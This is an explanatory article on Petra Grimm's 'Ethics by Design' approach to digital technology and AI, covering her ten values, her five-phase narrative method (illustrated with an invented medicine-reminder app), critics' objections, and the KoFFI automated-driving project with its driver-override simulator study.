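# Petra Grimm on building ethical values into AI and digital technology

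## Why does Petra Grimm want ethics built in at the design stage?

Ethics by Design is an approach to building technology in which developers consider ethical values from their first decisions through the whole life of the product. The phrase entered European debates on artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s, though German writers use it for technology in general. Advocates of the approach object to the usual practice, in which engineers build a product and ethicists comment afterwards, when little can still be changed.

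Petra Grimm is one of its German advocates. According to Steiner Verlag's *Petra Grimm*, a profile by one of her publishers, she became professor of media research and communication science at Stuttgart Media University (Hochschule der Medien) in 1998. There she founded the Institute for Digital Ethics (IDE), in 2013 by her account, and ran it with Tobias Keber and Oliver Zöllner. It formally opened in January 2014, and Hochschule der Medien's *Neues Dialogforum* announced it as the first of its kind in the German-speaking countries. Grimm uses "digital ethics" to mean media ethics combined with the ethics of computing, data, robots and AI, because, she argues, digital media now run through every part of society. She no longer heads the institute, though many pages still list her as its head. The programme for a conference on 17 June 2026, the Institut für Digitale Ethik's *Die verlockende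 Leichtigkeit der KI* (2026), lists her as professor emerita, schedules her farewell and names Clarissa Henning and Zöllner for the institute.

### The argument

Grimm makes her fullest case in her chapter of Mönig, Grimm and colleagues (2025), *Ethics by Design*, a German report that Dirk Lanzerath and Aurélie Halsband edited for the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences. She starts from the premise that technology is not neutral, but hardly argues for it. In her undated lecture slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung*, she again states it as a premise, just before she defines Ethics by Design. The supporting reasons come from her co-author Julia Maria Mönig, who wrote the report's opening chapter. Mönig begins with the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who held in 1986 that technology is neither good nor bad, and not neutral either. More usefully, she draws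 on the literature on design to point out that every design makes some features and options available and excludes others, so whoever chooses between them favours certain interests, knowingly or not.

In a second set of slides, *Was ist was?*, Grimm uses social media as an example. The large platforms depend on data and collect more of it the longer people stay. Their designers therefore use "dark patterns", interface tricks that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Such a platform works against its users' control over their own time, whatever they post on it. On this modest reading of the premise, people can still use a thing well or badly whatever its design, but the design makes some conduct easier. That is enough for Grimm's purpose, because it means that engineers cannot leave values to somebody else.

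Grimm uses history to explain why the matter has become pressing. Ethical supervision of research predates AI and grew out of medical scandals, above all the Tuskegee study of 1932 to 1972, in which researchers deliberately withheld treatment from African American men with syphilis. In the 1960s, dialysis machines were scarce and committees had to decide which patients would receive treatment, which showed that a new machine could create a moral problem. But Grimm dates a real "ethical turn" in the technical sciences only to the boom in digital technology and AI. Machines now assess people and make decisions about them. Her examples are algorithms that calculate the course of a patient's illness, or someone's performance at work or at school. The people rated by such systems often do not operate them, and so have little chance to correct them in use. Grimm does not make this point explicitly,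 but it strengthens her case for considering ethics at the design stage.

Another reason is responsibility. Grimm draws here on the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who argues that in complex systems it is now scarcely possible to say who acted and who must answer for the result. People now do most things to one another through technology that countless others have shaped over a long time. Older moral concepts, made for one person acting on another, fit such cases badly. Van den Hoven concludes that ethicists should study a system's design, its history, and the choices its designers leave to everyone else. Grimm had raised the same worry in an interview, TÜV Nord's *Petra Grimm* (2019), where she asked who will be responsible once machines increasingly decide for themselves and called for a new concept of responsibility.

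This step has a gap, because if countless people shape a system over many years, the design team is only one contributor among them and may be no easier to hold responsible than the operator. The design stage does have an identifiable group of people who can still change the system. That is reason enough to begin there, but it does not supply the new concept of responsibility that Grimm asked for.

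From these steps she concludes that developers must examine values while the design is still open. In the TÜV Nord interview she called Ethics by Design "the best way to tackle the problem at its roots". Ethicists and engineers would work together from the first brainstorming onwards, screening the project for ethical and legal questions and using empirical studies to find out which values matter to it. The team would then develop an awareness of those values and an attitude towards them, apply the findings to the product, evaluate it and adjust it. She said there was no other way to ensure responsible innovation in digital technology. That claim is far stronger than her argument supports. She was more careful in 2025, when she wrote that no simple formula would make any given development ethically harmless.

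Her definition, the same in both sets of slides, has three parts. Developers put ethical processes in place before they construct and design a technology, anticipate its possible consequences, and evaluate its applications and, where necessary, recalibrate them in the light of values. The last part allows for the times when foresight fails, so a single workshop at the start of a project would not satisfy her.

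The definition also settles an ambiguity in the term "Ethics by Design". The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, whom Mönig and colleagues quote, uses it only for giving autonomous systems an ability to reason ethically. She uses "Ethics in Design" for methods that help people analyse and evaluate what a system implies, and "Ethics for Design" for codes of conduct, standards and certification. In Dignum's terms, Grimm's approach is mostly "Ethics in Design". Grimm wants people to do the ethical reasoning, rather than teaching machines morality, and she wants to build in an occasion for that reasoning beforehand.

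### The methods she draws on

Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow, who developed the version that the European Commission recommends to research projects, date the idea of building ethics in at the design stage to the 2010s and suppose that it generalised "privacy by design". Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, published principles under that name in the 1990s for engineers to protect personal data in advance and by default, and European data protection law has since made a version of them compulsory. Grimm instead traces the idea to Batya Friedman's value-sensitive design in the late 1990s. The difference matters because privacy by design starts from a value that somebody has already chosen, while Friedman's method is largely a way of finding out which values are at stake. Grimm adopts this part of Friedman's method.

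Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. Suppose a team is planning an app that reminds patients to take their medicine. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies the stakeholders, meaning everyone the app affects. It affects patients directly, and their relatives and doctors perhaps indirectly. The team also asks which values are involved and where they conflict. Alerting the doctor after a missed dose makes the patient safer but takes away some of their autonomy. Some conflicts are between a moral value and a non-moral preference, such as wanting a cleaner screen.

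In the empirical investigation, the team uses social research methods, from surveys to long interviews, to learn how stakeholders see the technology and how they weigh one value against another. Stakeholders include organisations as well as individuals, so the team would also consult the clinic. The technical investigation examines which properties of the app promote a value and which obstruct it, including whether the patient can switch the alert off and where the record of missed doses goes. At this stage the team turns its findings into specifications. The work is iterative, so a technical discovery can lead the team to revisit its list of stakeholders.

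Friedman and her co-author David Hendry deliberately avoided tying the method to any particular technology, population or set of values. Grimm keeps its structure but adds arguments from duty, consequences and virtue to the study of values. She also wants tools that a team can use in practice, and she adds narrative theory, which gives her version its name, Narrative Ethics by Design.

Grimm also counts value-based engineering among these approaches. Sarah Spiekermann, who works on information systems in Vienna, and Till Winkler described it in 2020 as a way of reaching Ethics by Design. It is closer to ordinary engineering practice than Friedman's method is. The team first describes how and where the system will operate. It then collects values from stakeholders by asking questions drawn from different ethical theories: what good and harm the system may do, how it may affect its users' character,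 and which values people would defend as a matter of duty. The team ranks the answers, derives ethical requirements from the most important values, and translates these into system requirements. Finally, it examines the design for risks to those values and chooses measures against them. In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE published a similar standard, IEEE 7000, under which teams also record and communicate their decisions. An engineer can therefore trace a requirement back to the value behind it, whereas Grimm's three-part definition does not link requirements to values in this way.

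### Committees and parallel research

Many researchers in medicine, biology and the social sciences submit a proposal to an ethics committee, which approves or rejects it before they begin. Mönig and colleagues distinguish this review from Ethics by Design, even though it happens early. They take the distinction from Mathieu d'Aquin and his co-authors, who observed in 2018 that a committee makes a yes-or-no decision on whether research may go ahead and does no ethical research of its own. A team does not learn from that decision which of two workable designs would be better for the people concerned.

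A more ambitious arrangement is known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. It has forerunners in the bioethics of the 1960s and 1970s, and genome researchers introduced the term in the late 1980s. Specialists in ethics, law and social science study the consequences of a technology, often as a separate part of the same funded project, but they frequently work beside the engineers instead of with them. D'Aquin and his co-authors cite REVERIE, a project with European Union funding in which one task was to investigate possible ethical implications. The results of that task arrived at the same time as those of the whole project, too late to influence it.

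REVERIE shows that the fault can occur, but one project cannot show how common it is. The label "ELSI" is not to blame, since Mönig's example of success, the driving project KoFFI, in which the IDE took part, also used it for its ethical work. In KoFFI, however, the partners exchanged findings as they went along. Grimm consistently wants ethics included from the start, though her position on the neighbouring terms is a little unsettled. She notes that "integrated research", a newer name for bringing other disciplines into engineering, also covers economic, cultural and aesthetic questions, and she complains that ethics then loses its central place. Yet her slides on social media recommend integrated research, which she defines there as engineers, ethicists and lawyers cooperating from the beginning, monitoring the project continuously and involving the people it affects.

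### Objections

Some critics think that involving ethicists early makes matters worse. In a 2016 article that Mönig cites, the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls Ethics by Design paternalistic and contrasts it with what he terms "pro-ethical design", which is meant to prompt people to reflect on a choice without making it for them. For example, a program could start with its most private data setting switched on, or it could require users to pick a setting before it starts. The first approach protects more people, since many never change a default, but the second leaves the decision with them.

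Lanzerath and Halsband raise the same worry in their preface to Mönig and colleagues. When designers build a principle into software as a default, for instance to protect data or a particular group of people, users may just follow the default and never notice that they had a responsibility of their own. Kantians and discourse ethicists find this hard to accept because they think moral judgement has to be a person's own work. Virtue ethicists have a related objection, since they understand good conduct as the expression of a character formed over time, a process that nobody can automate.

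Grimm does not reply to Floridi in her chapter, but some of her proposals bear on his argument. Autonomy is one of the ten values on her list. In the slides on social media, she asks companies for designs that let people decide how long they stay, and she wants users to learn how platforms modify their behaviour and how they might resist. These measures support users' judgement, but they do not cover the harder case in which a design team settles a question for people who will never know that it was open. Grimm's process includes asking stakeholders for their views during development, but those a team interviews are a small sample of the people who will later live with the product. Most of the moral reflection in her method happens among developers, while the preface is about everyone else.

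A second drawback of such a default is that people may not be able to see whose values it serves. Lanzerath and Halsband describe an ethical black box in which designers embed a norm, users cannot tell what assumptions lie behind it, and a set of values spreads without public discussion or democratic negotiation. They ask whose ethics it is and who decided. They also worry that teams will treat whatever is technically easy to implement as morally right. Mönig reports the related charge that the values are Eurocentric or "Western", which Spiekermann and Winkler tried to address in advance with a requirement of their own.

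Grimm says one advantage of Ethics by Design is that it reveals the conscious and unconscious values of the people who take part in a design or are affected by it. She also wants social media companies to document how they meet their responsibility. She answers the charge of cultural bias by defending a minimal universalism, which holds that some values, including those behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, concern all human beings even though cultures put them into practice differently. Her example is privacy. Interviews with stakeholders are supposed to show what such a value means in a particular place.

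Grimm's colleague Susanne Kuhnert, drawing on the philosopher Glenn Parsons, pointed out in 2025 that a survey shows what people find desirable, which need not be ethically desirable. Inferring one from the other confuses what is with what ought to be. Grimm calls the criticism justified. She writes that researchers in the field have not adequately explained, in theory or in method, how a team should reconcile the values it defined itself with those it found in interviews. She also acknowledges that an ethics of virtue can lead to quite different conclusions from an ethics of duty or of consequences. She suggests setting out the competing perspectives openly and letting the participants choose. This helps make the values less hidden, but it also leaves the question of who decides with the people in the room, which is where Lanzerath and Halsband began.

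Their own conditions for an acceptable Ethics by Design are stricter. They ask for openness about its normative foundations, room for argument within the design process, continual attention to who holds power in it, and structures that tolerate well-founded dissent. In 2019, the German government's Data Ethics Commission had similarly advised against leaving developers alone to decide which principles to implement, and when. Grimm goes some way towards this by involving stakeholders, but she doesn't say, in either her definition or her account of the process, what happens when a stakeholder disagrees with the team and is overruled.

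One objection to Grimm's approach is that designers who ask how to build a system well have already agreed to build it. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised it in 2016 against the wider practice of designing with values, which in their view gives little help in deciding whether to withhold or withdraw a system. Mark Coeckelbergh extended the objection to Ethics by Design in 2020, saying that the approach could become a barrier to ethics in such cases. He added that it assumes people can fully articulate their values, which they cannot always do. Grimm has at least the outline of an answer to this last point, since she uses stories and narrative interviews to reach attitudes that people would not state if asked directly. She has no answer to the main objection. Her process runs from screening through development and evaluation to an improved prototype. A team may produce alternative designs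 along the way, but she never tells it to consider stopping, whereas an ethics committee, though cruder, can reject a project.

In SHARESPACE, another project with European funding, the researchers used Ethics by Design and found ethical problems that they could not expect to resolve before the project ended. They responded by combining this method with an approach they called "Good Enough Ethics". That may have been sensible, but it also shows that a team can find a problem early, fail to solve it and continue with the project.

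As a remedy, Mönig proposes at the end of her chapter that Ethics by Design include the option of red lines, points at which developers refrain from deploying a technology or take it out of use. In its guidance, the Commission already gives a limited example when it tells developers to make sure that an AI system does not decide fundamental personal matters without human oversight and a means of redress. That rule restricts what a system may do, whereas Mönig's red lines would also cover whether it should be in use at all. She does not say where to draw these lines or who could make a company keep to them. If only the developer can enforce a line, it depends on the developer's willingness to abandon a product it has paid to develop, and Mönig herself warns that voluntary rules must not soften binding law.

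## Which values does she name, and how do they become design decisions?

Grimm lists ten values: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, freedom, transparency and explainability, justice, health, truth and truthfulness, security, and sustainability. In Mönig and colleagues, she offers them as a starting point for design teams. She writes that nobody can fix in advance which values matter for every technology, and that a team may well discover others once it learns whom its product will affect and in what setting.

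She defines a value as an idea or ideal of what is desirable, which people use as a standard, sometimes unconsciously. The word has no settled meaning, and in 1971 the sociologist Rüdiger Lautmann found 180 definitions of it in the literature. She compiled the list from guidelines on AI and human-machine interaction, the 2019 report of the Data Ethics Commission and her own earlier research. Her colleague Tobias Keber, in his introduction to Brink, Grimm and colleagues (2024), *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik*, reports that one of her sources, an inventory of guidelines kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, held 167 of them in 2020. He also partly accepts the critics' complaint that companies publish such documents as a fig leaf. If a value appears in many guidelines, that shows that many organisations profess it, but not that it deserves its place on the list.

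### What the values require of an AI system

Grimm gives examples for each value, and it is mainly these that make the value specific enough for an engineer to build or check. Under autonomy, she asks that people should not depend on AI or be at its mercy, that it should not manipulate them or judge them morally, and that they should be able to switch between digital products and services. To make switching practical, developers have to provide a way for people to take their data with them.

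Privacy means that a provider collects personal data only for fixed purposes and on a legal basis, lets people inspect, correct and delete it, and takes special care with children and others who need protection. Grimm also wants providers to let people use their services without personalisation. A video platform, for example, would need a recommendation system that works without a profile of the viewer.

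Justice covers what writers in English usually call fairness. Developers should check their data for potential discrimination and avoid systematic errors, including by technical means, and nobody should lose access to goods, services or social life because of a digital system. If an automated decision would considerably affect how someone lives, a person should review it and have the last word. Fairness is difficult to measure. Mönig points out that metrics intended to protect the same value do not necessarily achieve what developers use them for. Justice can also conflict with privacy. To test whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority, developers often have to know who belongs to it, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information. Grimm does not rank her ten values, so the team has to resolve such conflicts itself.

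Transparency requires developers to disclose that they are using AI and what criteria it uses to make decisions, and to promote methods for tracing its results. They must also explain enough, in terms the people affected can understand, for those people to exercise their rights and contest a decision. Publishing the source code would not meet this requirement, since most patients or job applicants could not use it.

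Grimm also includes under transparency a call to counter the humanising of AI. In her earlier slides on ChatGPT, *Generative KI aus Sicht der Digitalen Ethik*, she only asked whether we should. Her examples of humanising come from the field's vocabulary, in which machines learn, understand and decide, and ChatGPT "hallucinates". In her list of differences, humans have consciousness, free will, a conscience and a biological body, and can break rules, whereas AI processes information, simulates emotions and follows moral rules. The earlier slides also contrasted human generalists with specialised machines. Grimm left this contrast out of a later version, which was sensible because the same chatbot can now write code, draft letters and describe a photograph.

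She asserts these differences on the slides without arguing for them, and philosophers dispute several. The design requirement can be justified by a much weaker claim, that users may think a chatbot cares about them when its developers have no grounds to say so. In *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt*, Grimm, Trost and Zöllner observe that chatbots can simulate friendship and emotional closeness, and that people increasingly adapt to the machine's step-by-step logic. A developer could respond with plain wording, for instance by not having an app tell users that it is worried about them.

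The examples vary in precision. An engineer can test whether a service runs without a personal profile, but the advice to respect and protect dignity in the digital world mostly repeats the value. Grimm is more practical about security, where she advises developers to estimate how people might misuse a technology and to keep checking whether its purposes have changed. Sustainability includes making devices and software last longer.

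### Two other lists

Friedman and Hendry name thirteen values that system design often involves. Brey and Dainow limit themselves to six for AI and justify their choice with guidelines from well-known institutions and a meta-analysis of such guidelines. The table below pairs Grimm's values with their nearest counterparts, though the fit is often rough.

| Grimm | Value-sensitive design | Brey and Dainow |
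|---|---|---|
| Dignity | – | Human agency |
| Autonomy | Autonomy, informed consent | Human agency |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Freedom | – | Human agency |
| Transparency and explainability | – | Transparency |
| Justice | Freedom from bias, universal usability | Fairness |
| Health | Human welfare | Well-being |
| Truth and truthfulness | – | – |
| Security | – | – |
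| Sustainability | Environmental sustainability | Well-being |
| – | Accountability | Accountability and oversight |
| – | Trust, ownership and property, courtesy, identity, calmness | – |

Truth has no counterpart in the other lists. Grimm comes from media research, and her examples are disinformation, conspiracy stories and social bots, which concern online platforms more than hospital software. More surprisingly, her ten values don't include accountability, although much of her case for considering ethics early rests on how hard it is to say who is responsible. She covers part of it under justice, which includes human review of automated decisions.

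Trust is also missing from the list, although Grimm mentions it alongside transparency and privacy as an abstract value that people can derive from their own experience when they tell stories. She may have had a reason for leaving it off, since she asks in her slides whether people can trust technology at all or merely rely on it. She also holds that trust depends on truth, which is on the list.

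The European Commission's guidance builds on Brey and Dainow's six principles and is closer to engineering practice. It attaches requirements to each principle, some of them quite exact, and sets tasks for six stages of development, from specifying objectives to testing. According to Mönig, a team can apply the guidance without an ethicist, and technical expertise matters more. Grimm's institute wants ethicists in the team, so it needs a way for ethicists and engineers to discuss values.

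### Why values need stories

Keber says ethics is hard to put into practice partly because values are abstract, and he finds the same difficulty in law. He gives the example of the EU's rule on privacy by design. Four years after it took effect, companies still did not know exactly how to carry it out, even though they could be fined for breaches.

Grimm turns to stories because, she argues, a value on its own remains abstract, and people can experience it only in a story, which gives it a definite meaning and a context. She draws on narrative ethics, a current in philosophy that began in the United States with Martha Nussbaum, Richard Rorty and Alasdair MacIntyre and that Dietmar Mieth shaped in Germany. Its practitioners may analyse the stories in circulation, use stories to teach moral judgement, or, most importantly for design, ask people for their own stories and examine the values in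 them.

Her reading of AI is an example of the analytical kind. Grimm (2018) had already urged readers to understand society's stories about digitalisation, and to ask what is desirable, and for whom, instead of what is technically possible. In *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), a talk to a German society for clinical hypnosis, she sorted stories about AI under two Greek myths. Prometheus stole fire from the gods for humankind, and in Prometheus stories AI makes the economy more efficient, extends human abilities, makes life more enjoyable, heals the sick or transforms humanity altogether. Pandora opened a vessel and let out the evils of the world, and in Pandora stories people lose control and autonomy, their privacy, their jobs or a stable society, or AI goes to war.

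In her version of the exercise for ChatGPT, Grimm listed savings in the programming industry on the Prometheus side, and labour savings and job losses on the Pandora side. Nearly the same effect therefore appears on both sides. The owner of a software firm sees it as efficiency, but a programmer may lose a livelihood, so a team that hears from only one of them will overlook a value.

Grimm wants to turn both kinds of story into what she calls the golden digital middle way, with neither too much nor too little. It includes AI that serves the common good, secure basic rights, competition between providers and ethical training. The phrase echoes Aristotle, who located virtue between two extremes, but the middle can't be worked out from the stories alone. It makes no sense to aim for a moderate amount of both a cure for cancer and mass surveillance. Her proposal is better understood as a third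 story that needs its own justification.

### The five phases

Grimm thinks earlier methods do not explain well enough how a team should analyse values and find them empirically, how ethicists and developers should organise their dialogue, or how a team should develop alternative designs and simulate their use. She considers Friedman's seventeen methods more like tools than methods with a theory behind them. She intends Narrative Ethics by Design to fill all three gaps.

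She mentions a health app as an example of a technology and, separately, safety against self-determination as a value conflict, but she does not follow a single case through the five phases. The example below combines the two, and its other details are invented. In it, a team is again developing the medicine reminder, which can alert a doctor after a missed dose.

The team begins with an ethical and legal screening to work out which values matter for the technology, what the law requires, where values conflict, and what standpoints the participants hold but may not have disclosed. It develops stories of possible use with the people affected. Grimm's examples under health, such as gaming addiction and cyberbullying, give the app's developers little help with missed tablets, so they have to add to her list immediately. They ask patients whether the doctor should hear about a missed dose, and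 most say yes. When they ask one patient to describe her last week, she says she skips her water tablet on days when she takes the long bus ride to her sister. An alert would report her deliberate choice as a lapse, so safety and self-determination conflict. Grimm uses narrative interviews to learn what a direct question would miss, though people can also embellish a story.

The second phase concerns awareness and attitude. The team shares the findings with everyone who works on the product, and the stories help developers see a situation from another person's position. Grimm wants them to form a lasting attitude based on feeling as well as argument. She also suggests that a team might measure itself against Aristotle's virtues, such as justice, truthfulness and moderation. In the example, an engineer who had treated every missed dose as an error hears about the bus ride and sees that a patient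 can have a good reason to miss one. The patient's doctor then tells of a man who quietly stopped taking his blood thinner and had a stroke, which shows the engineer that missed doses can also be dangerous.

In the third phase, the team develops the design by simulating it and sets the criteria for judging the result later. Grimm recommends two tools. For a Futures Wheel, participants write a change in the middle of a sheet, its immediate consequences around it, and the consequences of those further out. With the actant model, from narrative theory, they identify who pursues a goal, who or what helps, and what stands in the way. The app team puts the automatic alert in the middle of its wheel. As a consequence, the doctor phones after each missed dose. The patient finds the calls embarrassing and starts ticking off tablets she has not taken, and the doctor, misled by the record, raises the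 dose. The alert was meant to protect the patient but has made her less safe, so in the actant model the app has changed from her helper into her opponent. The team adopts two criteria: the record must stay accurate, and the app may send nothing without the patient's prior agreement.

The next steps are evaluation and steering. The team assesses the risks and its countermeasures, for instance with the institute's ELSI-SAT software, and develops alternative designs if it needs them. The app's developers compare three versions. The first sends an alert for every missed dose, and the second sends none. In the third, patient and doctor agree in advance which medicines are critical, and the app asks for a reason before it sends an alert. The third version meets both criteria best, but it leaves a patient who refuses all alerts without protection, and the team has to decide whether it can accept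 that.

In the fifth phase, which Grimm calls innovation optimisation, the team builds its findings into a detailed design and tests prototypes. If the patients dismiss the app's question without reading it, the developers return to the third phase and try another design. If they also learn that a daughter manages one patient's tablets, they go back to the interviews and add her as a stakeholder. Grimm models the process on a control loop, in which the findings of each phase feed back into earlier ones. She presents this as an ideal type and gives no rule for when a team may stop repeating phases.

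An invented case can make the steps easier to understand, but it cannot show that they work. The bus ride and the stroke are both good stories, but the team cannot determine from them how much each value should count, which is a limit of the method. A vivid story may also represent very few patients, and the team would need figures to find out.

### Cultures, surveys and rival theories

Under Grimm's minimal universalism, a value such as privacy can require different things in different cultures. A family in one culture may expect to be told about a missed dose, while a patient in another would regard that message as a betrayal. She cites the philosopher Markus Gabriel, himself a universalist, who holds that the gap between universal values and the circumstances in which they are applied can never close completely. Grimm concedes that even with stakeholder interviews, the question of how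 to apply a value will keep coming up, and that a team must try to reach consensus on it.

Her own list shows how easily local assumptions enter. Under freedom, she asks people to accept the limits that general laws place on free expression, which closely follows Article 5 of Germany's constitution. A value can be universal even if her examples of it are German, but a team in another country would have to rewrite more of the list than its ten headings suggest.

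Grimm writes that teams must respect the values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without offsetting them against each other or suspending them for supposed practical constraints or cultural sensitivities. The developers of the health app cannot follow this literally, because protecting a patient's life conflicts with leaving the decision to her. Grimm herself has the team look for such conflicts in the first phase. She may mean only that no team may drop one of these values altogether. On that reading, the developers could restrict self-determination for safety, but they would have to show that no milder measure would be enough.

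The objection to surveys is more damaging. Suppose nine patients in ten want automatic alerts. Parsons argues that such findings are ambiguous and do not lead to a clear course of action. The nine may want safety, peace of mind for their families, or simply whatever the doctor recommends. Even if their motives are clear, Kuhnert's point still holds that what the nine want does not by itself justify alerting the tenth patient's doctor.

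Grimm admits that nobody has adequately justified how to combine surveyed values with reasoned ones. This problem is central to her method because she introduced the method partly to explain how teams should analyse values and find them empirically. Her interviews may well help teams find values, and her list gives them a starting point for reasoning, but none of the five phases includes a rule for when surveyed and reasoned values conflict.

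The slides on social media contain the beginnings of one. In them, Grimm looks at values from the viewpoint of the people affected and has the participants weigh them by negotiation and consensus, based on existing guidelines, laws and an underlying view of human beings. For the health app, data protection law might well entitle the tenth patient to refuse, whatever the other nine prefer. Where the law leaves the matter open, a consensus again shows only what some group was willing to accept, and Kuhnert's objection applies to it too.

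The team could take the missing reasons from an ethical theory, but the theories disagree. A consequentialist would weigh the strokes prevented against the false records and needless calls, and might favour automatic alerts. Someone who starts from duties would first ask whether the patient had consented. A virtue ethicist might ask whether the app makes patients better at looking after themselves and doctors more attentive, or lets both make less effort. Grimm would leave the choice of theory to the participants, but a team that chooses after comparing the designs can pick whichever theory justifies the cheapest design. Although she does not suggest it, the team could guard against this by choosing and recording its ethical perspective in the third phase of her sequence, when it already fixes its criteria, before the evaluation in the fourth.

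## What happened when the institute worked with engineers?

KoFFI (Kooperative Fahrer-Fahrzeug-Interaktion) was a German research project on how drivers and automated cars can cooperate. It gave the institute a real case to work on, unlike the invented medicine reminder. The federal research ministry funded it from November 2016. *KoFFI-Code* (Grimm and Mönig, 2020) gives its end date as January 2020, while Stuttgart Media University's project page, *KoFFI*, gives October 2019. Bosch coordinated the work with Daimler's research department, the speech technology firm EML European Media Laboratory, Heilbronn University, the University of Ulm's institutes for media informatics and for psychology, and the IDE. KoFFI was among the institute's first attempts at Ethics by Design. Grimm set out her five phases later, so the project tests the ideas behind them but not the sequence itself.

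The engineers were working on cars that can drive themselves only in some conditions, so the car and its driver have to pass control back and forth. Each sometimes has the better view. *Safely on the road as a man-machine team*, from the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, gives the example of a driver stuck behind a tractor in dense fog. The driver cannot see far enough to overtake, but the car can see through the fog with its radar and pass safely. On a clear day, people usually see further than the sensors, which reach only a few hundred metres.

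### What the ethicists did

Grimm led the work on ethical and social questions, and Keber led a legal assessment. The ethicists drew up a matrix of values at the start and revised it during the project. They held a round table with experts, discussed values with the partners and conducted narrative interviews with potential drivers of such a car. They also added ethical questions to the engineers' experiments and developed interfaces that would let drivers control their own data.

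In *Die Zusammenarbeit von Industrie, Ethik und Wissenschaft im Forschungsverbund*, Kuhnert and Grimm (2020) name two main challenges. One was to protect drivers' data effectively. The other was to find a design that took account of how automation changes people's understanding of themselves and their scope for action. They think the second reflects a choice for society as a whole about whether to place human autonomy above the autonomy of machines or to reconcile the two.

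The interviews were most useful on privacy. People described the car as a private space where they could relax and have confidential conversations they had no other place for. They found the idea of a constantly listening car eerie. These answers give developers a reason to ask whether the microphone should be on at all, in addition to the question a data protection lawyer would ask about where the recordings go. Grimm and Mönig do not say in the code how many people they interviewed, so it is unclear how common this feeling is among drivers.

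### The KoFFI-Code

The code sets out the project's ethical recommendations in fourteen general principles, advice on highly automated driving, and a 43-question self-assessment for development teams. Grimm and Mönig also condensed the values into five imperatives for developers: do no harm, check whether the system is fair, protect privacy, allow freedom of action and decision, and make sure that people can understand the system. The partners thought that automated driving particularly affected privacy, autonomy, transparency and trust. Trust is absent from Grimm's later list of ten values, but it would be hard to leave out in a car because a driver who distrusts the system may fight it at the wrong moment.

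The code suggests protecting privacy by having drivers switch on the voice assistant with a physical button, instead of keeping a microphone always on, and by storing voice data in the car. Grimm and Mönig point out that local storage goes further than the law requires, since companies may keep such data in the cloud if they keep it secure.

For transparency, drivers should also be able to understand why the car asks them to take over or why it has overridden them, and the questionnaire includes a question on whether the car gives its reason after intervening. To protect autonomy, the team must say whether drivers can switch off functions that do not affect the driving, and whether they can overrule the car with a button in an emergency. The advice on discrimination is to let users choose the gender of the assistant's voice and to offer a neutral one. According to the same advice, making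 the neutral voice compulsory could itself seem patronising.

Some questions concern the researchers' own conduct. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person controls a vehicle that seems to drive itself, and the team has to state when it will tell participants. Grimm and Mönig also propose an online channel where users can raise ethical concerns after the launch and receive a reply. They modeled it on a Bosch team that handles reports of security flaws.

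Unlike the five phases, the code advises teams to consider during design whether there are red lines they should not cross. It raises this in connection with military uses and does not specify any red lines. It still comes closer to answering the objection that Ethics by Design never considers stopping than Grimm does in her later account of the process.

The questionnaire has no score and no right or wrong answers, because its authors do not believe ethics can be measured on a scale. They recommend that teams document the process so that experts can discuss open questions and check whether the team considered ethics throughout. Without a score, a team could admit that its car never gives reasons and carry on regardless, though the documentation would at least make that answer harder to forget.

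### A car that overrules its driver

The question right after the one about the driver's emergency button is about a "guardian angel", a function that lets the car override the driver. A car could have both, and the code does not settle which should take priority.

The partners had already studied the guardian angel. *Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018), which Kuhnert and Grimm co-wrote, reports a test with 24 people in a Bosch driving simulator. Each participant drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out, and the simulated car braked and steered aside by itself, preventing an accident. On the other, the experimenters asked participants to take a photograph and write to a friend, so that they missed a road sign. The car then braked hard and made the turn for them, which prevented only a detour. On each route,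 half the participants heard beeps and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

After the near-accident, 23 of the 24 said they wanted the function in their own car. They were divided over the automatic turn. One participant, who often gets lost, liked it, while another feared losing driving skills. Maurer and colleagues suggest letting drivers switch it off. The two situations are not fully comparable, because on the second route the drivers were distracted and the hard braking felt like an emergency, so a gentler turn might have won more support.

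Participants preferred speech to beeps, although their ratings of how demanding the drive was did not differ significantly. Eight of the twelve who heard only beeps during the automatic turn disliked the message, compared with two of the twelve who heard an explanation. A drawback of speech was that some people waited longer before driving on after the near-accident, and one asked whether driving on was now allowed.

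At the end, the participants answered five open questions from the institute about autonomy, responsibility and trust. Only eight were now willing to hand control to the car in critical situations, while ten were undecided and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues take the drop from 23 to eight as a sign of unsteady opinions, but part of it comes from how the questions were asked. Earlier, people had said yes or no to a function that had just saved them from a crash. Now they wrote freely about what makes a system trustworthy and whether they trust people and technology differently, and the researchers sorted their answers. Someone can consistently want a car that brakes in an emergency and still refuse to give up control whenever the road becomes dangerous.

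The result is still a reason for caution about a method that relies on experience and stories, because the simulator gave people a vivid experience of the car being right and never put them through a needless emergency stop. When asked about a system that had behaved erratically and lost their trust, 14 participants said they would not use it again and two said they would. If the simulation had included a false alarm, there might have been far fewer than 23 supporters. The participants were also an unusual group. They came from Bosch and Pforzheim University of Applied Sciences, 20 were under forty, and all but one described themselves as having a high affinity for technology.

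Safety and autonomy conflict more sharply here than in the health app. All but one of the participants wanted a warning before the car took over, but the function is meant for accidents that leave no time to warn the driver or ask for consent. Maurer and colleagues write that a car able to avoid an accident is ethically obliged to intervene. They give no argument for this, and strictly speaking only the people who build the car can have such an obligation. A good argument for intervening is that the police officers in the other car never agreed to bear the risk of the driver's mistake, and the driver's autonomy does not extend to endangering them.

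In their talk the following year, *Privacy and Ethics in Highly Automated Driving*, Kuhnert and Mönig (2019) proposed seven draft principles. One was that technology should never force moral decisions on people and must always leave them enough freedom to make personal ones. The guardian angel is compatible with this principle if the driver has overlooked something, since the car then does what the driver would have wanted. It is harder to justify when a driver acts deliberately. One participant believed he had the junction under control and replied to the car's explanation, "don't talk nonsense! You're lying!" He may have been wrong, but another driver in his position could be right. Maurer and colleagues leave it to later research to establish whether an intervention follows a driver's error or intention.

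### What changed in the car

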